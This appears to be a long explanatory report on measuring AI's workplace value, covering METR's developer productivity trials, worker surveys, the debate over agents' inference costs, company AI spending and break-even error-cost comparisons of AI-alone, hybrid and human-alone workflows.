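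A more direct approach is to have the hybrid workflow, people alone and AI alone all do the same tasks. Few researchers test all three. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI. The 420 included papers gave 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI, but only 171, about 9%, also measured AI alone. Hybrids did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The same researchers' earlier meta-analysis, of mostly older systems, found much the same pattern. The second figure from *AutoAnalysis* comes only from the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest.

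Cost is only a weak reason for the gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes three-arm tests for AI research tasks, points out that recruiting skilled people and designing a standard way for them to work with AI are expensive. But adding an AI-only run costs very little once a human baseline exists, so most of the 420 papers left out what was probably the cheapest arm. The inventory experiment by Baek and colleagues ran all three arms with identical customer demand and deliveries, so no arm had an easier game.

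Someone also has to check the finished work from every arm without knowing which arm it came from. Lijo recommends doing this after the work is handed over, since one arm may be faster only because more errors get through. The reviewer's approval can't replace this check. In the example above, 12 of the 69 drafts the reviewer accepted were wrong. People working alone also make mistakes, so their output needs the same check.

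The AI-alone arm can easily be too weak. Many studies allow the AI a single attempt, whereas the hybrid workflow includes a draft, a review and often a complete redo. Suppose that a second model checks drafts as well as the human reviewer did, and the first model keeps drafting until one passes. If every draft has an independent 60% chance of being right, 57 out of every 69 accepted drafts will be right, a success rate of 83%. That is higher than both hybrid results in the table, and it takes fewer than 1.5 drafts per task on average. But the rate stays at 60% if the model fails on the same 40 tasks every time, so researchers have to run the AI with retries and checking to find out how much these raise its success rate.

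In a note on comparing people and agents at equal expenditure, METR treats generating several answers and picking the best as part of setting up an AI properly. It recommends counting every cost, including any experiments the agent runs, and telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day. The AgentDS competition was far from an equal-budget comparison because it gave agents far less time than teams.

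The answer also depends on the person's skill. Suppose a novice gets 50% of the same tasks right alone, wrongly rejects 5% of correct drafts, catches 40% of wrong ones and gets 40% of the rejected tasks right. Together, the novice and the model get 65% right, compared with 50% for the novice alone and 60% for the model alone. A study of novices would therefore show synergy, while a study of the more skilled person, with h_r at 65%, would show worse results with the same model.

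*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests giving the same tasks to high-skilled and low-skilled people working with AI, and to the AI alone. No engineer should do the same task twice, since anyone who has seen it before will do better. The post estimates that testing a new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000, or more if the tasks needed specialists.

### METR's trial with software developers

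METR's developer trials meet some of these requirements better than almost any other study of AI at work, and they show how difficult it can be to run even two arms. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, that they already wanted to work on. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

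The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but issues took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects contributed to the slowdown, because they were already fast without help and the AI lacked context that they had never written down. AI might well have saved time on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

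AI can raise counts of lines of code or finished tasks by writing longer code or encouraging people to split up their work, even if they get no more done. The developers in this trial chose the issues before the draw, which protects the trial from this problem.

The trial's only baseline was people without AI, so it could test for augmentation but not synergy. It measured speed and found that AI slowed people down. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves but typically left out documentation and tests that the projects required. At that time, AI alone would probably have failed on most of these issues if the standard was code that the project would accept.

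Nobody did a blind audit of the finished code, although other developers on each project usually reviewed it before accepting it. The closest proxy for errors is the time developers spent on fixes after that review. Lijo calculated that they spent 14.9 minutes per issue with AI allowed and 9.7 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Several answers from one dataset

Lijo reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data, then showed that a different summary of the same 246 issues gives 24%. The 19% is the typical proportional change per issue (a geometric mean), while the 24% is the change in total hours, which matters more to a manager who pays by the hour. One measure can show a slowdown when the other shows a speedup. Suppose one task takes 1 hour without AI and 2 with it, and another takes 10 hours without AI and 8 with it. The geometric mean of the two ratios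 is 1.26, a slowdown of 26%, but the total falls from 11 hours to 10.

Comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but this is misleading because the issues randomly assigned to AI happened to be ones that developers had expected to take longer, at 116 minutes on average against 106 for the other issues. The 19% and 24% figures are both adjusted for this difference.

The result is also uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 19% estimate runs from 2% to 39%. A method that Lijo considers better suited to so few people gives an interval that just includes zero. Lijo estimates that a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues and more developers.

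We can infer very little from the average about how often AI helped. Developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long the same issue would have taken the other way. If half the issues in each arm took one hour and half took three, AI may have changed nothing, or it may have cut every three-hour issue to one hour and lengthened every one-hour issue to three, in which case it helped on half of them. The recorded times would be identical. Applying this reasoning to METR's data, Lijo finds that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%. AI could therefore save time on most tasks and still cause an average slowdown, if it lost a lot of time on the others. A firm that could predict which tasks AI would speed up might gain from using it selectively.

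### Developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned readers not to rely on them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
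| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 figures suggest a speedup, but neither is distinguishable from zero. A larger problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

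Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. For example, if AI halves the time on 50 of a developer's 100 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer submits all 50 tasks where AI makes no difference but only 10 of those where it helps, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of about 8%.

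Some developers also did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the average recorded time without AI is too low, which makes AI look less useful than it was.

Finally, measured task times became unreliable. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent, work on something unrelated for an hour and then return to check the result. It is unclear whether that task took ten minutes or seventy. Counting all seventy would understate the benefit of AI, because the developer did other useful work during that hour. A trial that times one task at a time will also tend to miss the benefit of running several agents at once.

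METR concludes that developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to account for the tasks and developers missing from the data. The speedup was 6% in the full sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the best cases in the data raised the overall speedup to about 20%. These assumptions favour a large effect, but the estimate could still be too low, because AI may have sped up the withheld tasks more than any that developers submitted.

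### Old tasks and new tasks

Even without refusals, people change what they work on once they have AI, and the measured gain depends on which tasks researchers time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces 4 documents and 8 code changes instead of 4 of each.

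The old workload of 4 documents and 4 code changes would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. The new workload of 4 documents and 8 code changes would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes 8, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures, provided the engineer divides the day sensibly. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by 41%. The gap between the two workload gains widens as AI gets faster. If AI makes code changes five times as fast, the gain is 67% for the old workload, 200% for the new workload and 124% in value.

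Developers in METR's trials list their tasks in advance, so the trials measure something close to the old workload, although developers who already rely on AI may list tasks they would once have skipped. Studies based on records of AI use measure the new workload. In January 2026, seven METR staff produced 5,305 transcripts while working with the coding agent Claude Code, and a METR researcher had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. By this estimate, the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast (METR, 2026).

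The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a small sample from one person, about 47% of the estimated no-AI time came from tasks the person would not have done without AI. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half is only 2.5 times as fast overall. The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once, which may explain part of the speed, but some of the extra output may have had little value. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates of engineers' effort, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

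### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast. On three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The engineer example predicts a difference in that direction.

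The respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both findings could be right, but the developers in the trial had also been sure they were faster.

There are other reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to review published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

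Companies sometimes use much smaller surveys to support important claims. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 and found that the company's survey of how people used its model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR still considers surveys useful, and recommends asking managers about the value their staff produce. Managers may judge more soberly, though they may be biased if they approved the spending on AI. If people exaggerate by about the same amount each year, surveys may be better at showing whether gains are growing than at measuring their size.

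### Designs in which everyone keeps AI

Since many developers now refuse to work without AI, some researchers have looked for comparisons that do not require them to. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared the change in output at firms that had just adopted the tools with the change over the same period at firms that had not. The main weakness of this approach is that firms choose when to adopt, and may make other changes at the same time.

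Chen and Stratton found that coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but software output did not rise as much. With agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A trial that measured time only until the developer finished writing would have counted the gain in coding but missed the reviewers' extra work. The baseline was again work without AI, this time for whole firms, so the study can show augmentation but not synergy.

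Another option is to compare two models. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

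This design solves several problems with the earlier trials. Participants cannot withhold tasks, nobody has to give up AI, and counting only active time avoids confusion over time spent waiting for agents. But the result covers only one script, and other tasks could give a very different figure. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* also warns that tests of successive models may overstate progress, because AI companies train new models on the kind of valuable, easily graded task that suits such a test.

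The figure of 1.8 compares two hybrids, so it measures the benefit of a better model and isn't evidence of augmentation or synergy. Testing for synergy would also require each model's results on the same script without a person, at the same total cost. Eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200, so the budget for the AI alone should include that amount for further attempts and for checking them.

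## Adding up inference, labour and errors

An employer who knows how often each workflow succeeds still has to compare the workflows' costs, including the later costs of mistakes. Timing the work alone can be misleading. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six, leaving two wrong figures for someone else to deal with. If that takes the other person more than the 28 minutes saved, the unchecked brief is more expensive overall.

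### What belongs in the total

| Cost | What to include |
|---|---|
| Inference | Every run, including failed, abandoned and repeated ones |
| Specification | Time spent writing the request and collecting the files it needs |
| Waiting | Time when a person is held up and cannot do other work |
| Review | Reading, testing and looking things up, for good drafts as well as bad |
| Repair and redoing | Work on drafts that the reviewer rejects |
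| Tools and set-up | Licences, integration, security, training and test cases, divided by the number of tasks |
| Escaped defects | The later cost of every error still in the output at handover, whoever made it |

People working without AI have many of these costs too. They need instructions and software, a supervisor may check their work, and some of their errors go undetected.

Costs are easy to count twice. An earlier proposal by Lijo added the time for a full redo to measured completion times that already included it. An employer who times staff from receiving a task to handing it over has already counted the time spent on specification, waiting, review and repair, and should add only the costs of inference, tools and errors missed before handover.

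The set-up cost per task falls as volume rises. Spending $20,000 to connect a model to a firm's files adds $20 to each of 1,000 tasks, but only $2 to each of 10,000. In the British breast-screening model, the licence made up only about a third of the AI's cost per examination. Research tasks can also require computing power for experiments, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists separately from the cost of running the AI.

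Failed runs matter most on long tasks. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with every five hours that a task would take a person. A five-hour task then takes two attempts on average, and a ten-hour task takes four. In the base case, an attempt costs about $17.60 for each hour the task would take a person, whose time costs $150 an hour. The table leaves out the model's smaller items.

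| Time a person needs | Cost of one attempt | Average attempts | AI cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $18 | 1.15 | $20 | $150 |
| 5 hours | $88 | 2 | $176 | $750 |
| 10 hours | $176 | 4 | $704 | $1,500 |
| 20 hours | $352 | 16 | $5,632 | $3,000 |

The agent becomes more expensive than the person when tasks reach about 15.5 hours. Halving the price of inference would raise that threshold to 20.5 hours, and doubling the length of task the agent can manage at a given success rate would raise it to 31 hours.

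Stakenborg, who has since revised the model, points out that a firm can break a long job into stages. If the agent did the 20-hour task as four five-hour stages, it would need eight short attempts on average, costing $704 instead of $5,632. But someone would have to check each attempt and fit the stages together. A firm with a suitable person available would also be unlikely to pay for 16 attempts at the whole task, because it could give that person the work after the first or second failure.

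### What an hour of labour costs

An employee's time costs more than their wage. Suppose an analyst earns $100,000 a year. Payroll taxes, pension and insurance add $30,000, and equipment, office space and management add $20,000. Over 52 forty-hour weeks, or 2,080 hours, the wage is about $48 an hour. But after holidays, illness, training and meetings, the analyst might spend only 1,500 hours on the firm's tasks. The full cost is then $150,000 divided by 1,500, or $100 an hour.

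The full cost is the right figure for deciding how many people to employ, but it can be wrong for planning next week's work. Saving an hour of a salaried employee's time saves no cash if the firm pays the same salary. The benefit is then the value of whatever the employee does with that hour, which may be much more than $100 or nothing.

Supervising several agents makes labour harder to assign to tasks. Engineers sometimes run several agents in the background on different jobs, as Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, describes. The simplest method is to divide the full cost of the supervisor's time by the number of finished tasks:

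labour cost per task = supervisor's hourly cost ÷ tasks finished per hour

Suppose each task takes an agent 48 minutes, followed by 12 minutes of a $100-an-hour supervisor's attention.

| Agents running | Tasks finished per hour | Supervision per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 |
| 4 | 4 | $25 |
| 5 | 5 | $20 |
| 8 | 5 | $20 |

With one agent, the supervisor costs $100 per task if they wait while it works, but $20 if they do other useful work for the remaining 48 minutes. With four agents, they are busy for 48 minutes of each hour and idle for 12, so charging $20 per task would leave out their pay for the idle time. A sixth agent adds no output because five already take up the supervisor's whole hour.

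Real supervisors will reach this limit sooner. Agents finish at irregular times, so some drafts have to wait, and people need a moment to remember each job. If switching took three minutes per task, the maximum would fall from five tasks an hour to four. A busy supervisor may also check less carefully, so the employer should measure how many defects get past review with the number of agents it plans to use.

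### The dispute over inference costs

Inference has become a much larger expense as models have moved from answering questions to working for hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to the people they might replace. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent completes half the time. Ord defined the agent's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task of that length, divided by the horizon. If the horizon is two hours and a task of that length costs $20, the hourly cost is $10.

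Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending on its tests, because METR often keeps an agent running well after more computing has stopped helping. He instead used a METR chart that showed how each model's time horizon grew as the spending limit per task rose. He looked for the point on each curve where the hourly cost was lowest and the point where the curve had nearly flattened out.

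At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Costs were much higher nearer the models' limits, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours. The human engineers in the chart cost at least $120 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

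Ord warned against relying too heavily on the highest figures. The chart covered few models, and METR appeared to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. The true costs could have been several times lower.

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it selected successful runs on tasks whose length was 0.79 to 1.29 times the model's 50% time horizon. It estimated the inference cost of these runs from the number of tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers charge) and divided it by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For frontier models, inference typically cost about 3% as much as human labour, with no upward trend in this ratio from one model to the next.

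The methods differ mainly because an agent rarely spends its full limit. Suppose an agent spends $2 on each two-hour task it solves and $18 on each four-hour task. Raising its limit to $20 lets it solve some of the four-hour tasks, which lifts its fitted time horizon to two hours. Ord's method divides the $20 limit by two hours to get $10 an hour. But the agent spent $1 an hour on the shorter tasks and $4.50 an hour on the longer ones.

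The reply found the same problem in the real data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a spending limit above $10. Across the models examined, dividing the limit by the horizon overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. The time horizon still doubled about every three months when the reply counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of the cost of human labour, even when that fraction was one thirty-second.

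*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains why a rising cost per task need not be a problem. If an agent moves from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks and its cost per task doubles, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. The increase is more worrying if the agent's cost grows as a share of the human cost on tasks of the same size. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrated the idea with invented data.

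In the discussion below that post, Greenblatt also pointed out that METR's curves show how an agent performs when it is cut off early, rather than the best it could do if it planned for a small budget. GPT-5 often left part of the work until its budget had nearly run out, so its curve understates what it could achieve at low spending. Ord accepted that the curves do not show the best performance available at each cost.

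The 3% figure also has limitations. It covers only successful runs, and agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length. Including failures raised the median for models such as o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but changed it little for most others. The data included only total tokens for each run, so the reply's calculation assumed an even split between input and output tokens, which have different prices. METR had also used different scaffolds for different models.

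For a firm's accounts, the reply's method is the better starting point, because the firm pays for the tokens an agent uses and not for its spending limit. But the firm also has to include failed runs, as well as the human labour that neither side counted. Suppose a one-hour task costs $120 when a person does it, and an agent has an independent 50% chance of success at $3.60 per attempt, which is 3% of the human cost. If someone spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, an accepted result takes two attempts on average and costs $7.20 for inference and $80 for checking. So if the reply is right, checking matters far more to the total cost than the price of tokens. At the $120 an hour given for GPT-5 in Ord's analysis, inference alone would cost $240, twice what the person costs.

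Later work on prices supports parts of both arguments. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks of science, maths and software engineering. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

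The increase supports Ord's argument, because the benchmark questions did not get longer and so Greenblatt's harmless explanation cannot account for it. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. However, these are mostly short exam-style questions, and the increase does not show whether the cost was high relative to human labour.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available at its release, so the analysis could not show how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen to about a third. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate these savings, because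 small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them and can be less robust elsewhere.

METR (2026) has since proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which compares people and agents that have the same budget.

### What companies spend on AI

AI spending per employee varies widely between companies. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, began publishing this measure in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). The monthly figures below come from The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*. The last column shows these figures divided by 125 hours, one twelfth of the analyst's 1,500 productive hours a year.

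| Firms | AI spending per employee per month | Per productive hour |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $11.38 | $0.09 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $4.89 |
| Top 1% | $7,500 | $60 |

If labour costs $100 an hour, a firm in the top 1% needs about 60% more output per hour to keep its cost per task from rising. A firm in the top 10% needs about 5% more, and at the median firm almost any gain would be enough.

Ramp's figures include the inference cost of helping staff, but according to TechInformed they also include cloud computing and infrastructure, some of which may run products that the firm sells. The average covers both employees who never use AI and those who use it all day, and Ramp's customers may not be typical businesses.

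The same caution applies to a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, that Catanzaro's team spends far more on computing than on employees. The team works on deep learning, so its computing bill may include experiments and model training that an ordinary office would not need.

Firms have begun to limit this spending. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped it at $1,500 per employee per month, or $12 per productive hour on the same assumptions. Fortune (2026) reports that by September the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data were spending about $7,200 per employee, and that the figure was tapering off. It also found that companies were steering staff towards cheaper models by default.

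A cheaper model does not always make the whole workflow cheaper. If redoing a task costs $100, each percentage-point drop in the acceptance rate adds $1 to the average cost per task. Switching from a $5 draft to a $1 draft saves $4, so a four-point drop would cancel the saving.

In the GDPval calculation with GPT-5, reviewing a draft cost over 100 times as much as generating it. AI providers' invoices don't include this labour, so a finance department that tracks only its token bill would miss it, along with the longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton found at firms using agents.

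### Comparing the three workflows

The reviewed workflow in the previous section, in which the person accepts 69% of drafts and redoes the other 31%, still needs a price. Suppose a draft costs $5 (M), a review takes 18 minutes and costs $30 (R), and doing the whole task takes an hour and costs $100 (H). The review takes 30% as long as the task, close to the 27% in GDPval. The average cost of the hybrid is

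M + R + (1 − w)H = $5 + $30 + 0.31 × $100 = $66

The table uses both success rates from that example: 77.15% if the person gets 65% of the rejected tasks right, and 81.8% if they get 80% right.

| Workflow | Cost before errors | Right | Wrong at handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $5 | 60% | 40% |
| Hybrid, 77% success | $66 | 77.15% | 22.85% |
| Hybrid, 82% success | $66 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Human alone | $100 | 80% | 20% |

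Let C be the cost before errors, D the share of outputs that are wrong at handover, and K the later cost of each error. The total cost per task is C + DK. Two workflows have the same total at the break-even error cost

K* = (C₁ − C₂)/(D₂ − D₁)

where workflow 1 costs more to run but lets fewer errors through. Below K*, workflow 2 is cheaper overall, and above it workflow 1 is.

For the hybrid with 77% success, the comparison with AI alone gives

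($66 − $5)/(0.40 − 0.2285) = $61/0.1715 ≈ $356

The comparison with the human alone gives

($100 − $66)/(0.2285 − 0.20) = $34/0.0285 ≈ $1,193

AI alone is therefore cheapest when an error costs less than about $356, the hybrid when it costs between about $356 and about $1,193, and the human alone when it costs more.

With 82% success, the hybrid costs less than the human and makes fewer errors, so its total cost is lower whatever an error costs. Its total cost is also lower than that of AI alone when an error costs more than $61/0.218, or about $280. The table gives the total cost per task at three error costs.

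| Cost of one error | AI alone | Hybrid, 77% | Hybrid, 82% | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $85 | $112 | $102 | $140 |
| $600 | $245 | $203 | $175 | $220 |
| $2,000 | $805 | $523 | $430 | $500 |

The hybrid succeeds 77% of the time, less often than the person working alone, so it shows neither synergy nor augmentation in accuracy. It is still the best choice over a wide range of error costs. An employer who compared only AI alone and people alone would switch from AI to people at an error cost of $475 ($95/0.20), and would overpay on either side of that figure by leaving out the hybrid.

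The break-even error cost is useful because few employers know exactly what a mistake costs, though they may know whether it is nearer $50 or $5,000. Lijo recommends publishing the break-even figure so that readers can apply their own error costs, since a wrong number in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide do not cost the same. Health economists use the same calculation, called an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, to find the price of each extra unit of health from a more expensive treatment.

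When a study reports both time and accuracy, readers can calculate how large the loss from an error must be to outweigh the time saved. On a task that Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose to be beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, according to Lijo. Using AI there would be worthwhile only if, for every 10 minutes saved, a wrong answer caused a loss equivalent to less than about 53 minutes of work (10/0.19).

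### What can move the break-even points

The $1,193 figure is sensitive to estimation error because it comes from dividing by a difference of less than three percentage points. If the employer estimated the person's 65% success rate on rejected tasks from a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 72%. Even if every other figure were exact, the break-even with the human alone could be from about $700 to more than $4,000. An employer whose errors cost $1,500 would need more data before choosing between the two.

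Undercounting labour shifts both break-even points. If labour were counted at the analyst's wage of $48 an hour instead of the full cost of $100, the hybrid would appear to cost $34.28 and the human alone $48. The hybrid would seem cheapest for error costs between about $171 and $481. An employer with an error cost of $800 would therefore keep people on the whole task, even though the hybrid was better value.

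Extra costs that the hybrid and AI alone share affect only their comparisons with people. If writing a request for the model takes 12 minutes longer than briefing a colleague, and this adds $20, the hybrid costs $86 and AI alone costs $25. The gap between them is still $61, so the lower break-even point stays at $356, but the upper one falls from $1,193 to $491. If the extra costs were $34 or more, the less accurate hybrid would have no advantage over the person.

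So far every error has had the same cost, but errors from AI drafts may be more serious than people's own. In the hybrid with 77% success, about 12 of every 100 outputs contain a model error that the reviewer missed, and about 11 contain an error the person made when redoing the work. If the model's errors cost $800 each and the person's cost $500, the total per task is about $216 for the hybrid, $200 for the human alone and $325 for AI alone. The human alone is now cheapest, but the hybrid would be cheapest if all errors cost the same, whether $500 or $800.

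The AI alone may also make more than one $5 attempt. If a second model checked the drafts and retries were independent, as in the previous section, its success rate would be about 83%. If each check cost another $5, the average cost would be around $14.50 per task. AI alone would then cost less in total than both hybrids and the human at any error cost, and less than a single unchecked attempt once an error cost more than about $42.

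### Why cost per success misleads

Dividing each workflow's cost by its success rate seems to combine price and quality in one number.

| Workflow | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| AI alone | $8.33 |
| Hybrid, 82% success | $81 |
| Hybrid, 77% success | $86 |
| Human alone | $125 |

AI alone looks about ten times better than either hybrid. The ranking stays the same whether an error costs $5 or $5,000, because the calculation counts the money spent on failures but not the damage they do. Out of 100 tasks, AI alone gets 60 right and 40 wrong for $500, with no indication of which answers are wrong.

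Choosing the lowest cost per success always gives the same answer as minimising C + DK with K set to that lowest cost. In this example, that means assuming an error costs only $8.33, the price of getting another right answer from the AI. This is reasonable under the assumptions behind cost-of-pass, because a failure then only means trying again. If a customer is the first to notice the error, K should be the cost of putting it right.

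## How budgets and better models change the answer

The break-even calculations so far use a single price and success rate for each workflow. But on many tasks a firm can get a better result by spending more, and the best workflow at $2,000 may not be the best at $20,000. New models also change the comparison, sometimes within months.

### Spending on the agent first

A spending curve shows the score, such as the share of tasks completed or the speed of a program, that a person or an agent reaches at each level of spending. According to METR, agents' curves on most current tasks rise steeply and then flatten, while people's rise more slowly but for longer. Agents therefore tend to score higher at small budgets and people at large ones.

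Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a cheap robot that can reach only the lower apples on a tree. The robot picks quickly until the low branches are nearly bare, and then more robot time achieves little. People pick slowly but can reach every branch. In the model, the share of apples still on the tree is

c·e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − c)·e^(−r_H x_H)

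c is the share of apples the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose that a shop wants its website to load faster, and that the agent can find 40% of the possible improvements. Each $1,000 spent on the agent finds about 39% of those still left within its reach (r_A = 0.5). Each $1,000 of engineers' time finds about 5% of everything left (r_H = 0.05). The agent is the better buy at first. The next dollar buys equal progress from either once spending on the agent reaches

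ln[c(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − c)r_H)] / r_A

With these figures, that is ln(6)/0.5 thousand dollars, or about $3,580. By then the agent has found a third of all the improvements. Spending another $3,580 on the agent would find a further 6% of the total, while spending it on engineers would find 11%, so the rest of the budget should go to engineers.

| Budget | Engineers alone | Agent alone | Best plan |
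|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% | 25% | 25% (agent alone) |
| $5,000 | 22% | 37% | 38% |
| $10,000 | 39% | 40% | 52% |
| $20,000 | 63% | 40% | 71% |
| $40,000 | 86% | 40% | 89% |

Synergy here depends on the budget. The hybrid shows no gain over the better baseline at $2,000, a 12-point gain at $10,000, and only a 3-point gain at $40,000. Two experiments with the same engineers and the same agent could therefore lead to opposite conclusions because their budgets differed.

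Engineers alone would need about $8,110 to find the third that the agent finds for $3,580. The agent saves about $4,530, and the same amount on any larger project. That is nearly a fifth of the bill if engineers alone would have cost $24,500, but under 2% if they would have cost $250,000.

In this example, increasing the agent's reach saves more than lowering its price. Halving the price raises the saving to about $6,700, while doubling the reach from 40% to 80% raises it to about $22,900. If the agent could find everything that engineers can and still worked faster per dollar, it would never make sense to switch back to people.

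The model probably makes the hybrid look worse than it would be, for three reasons. It ignores any help the agent gives engineers with their own work. It also ignores any human discovery that opens up new improvements for agents. Finally, it assumes that engineers search at random, when in practice they could skip the kinds of improvement that the agent has already looked for.

### What METR found on the NanoGPT speedrun

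An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a person given the same budget. In the website example, the horizon is about $10,100, but the point at which to switch to people came earlier, at $3,580. A shop that spent $10,100 on the agent would have found 40% of the improvements, the same as with engineers alone, while the best plan would have found 52%.

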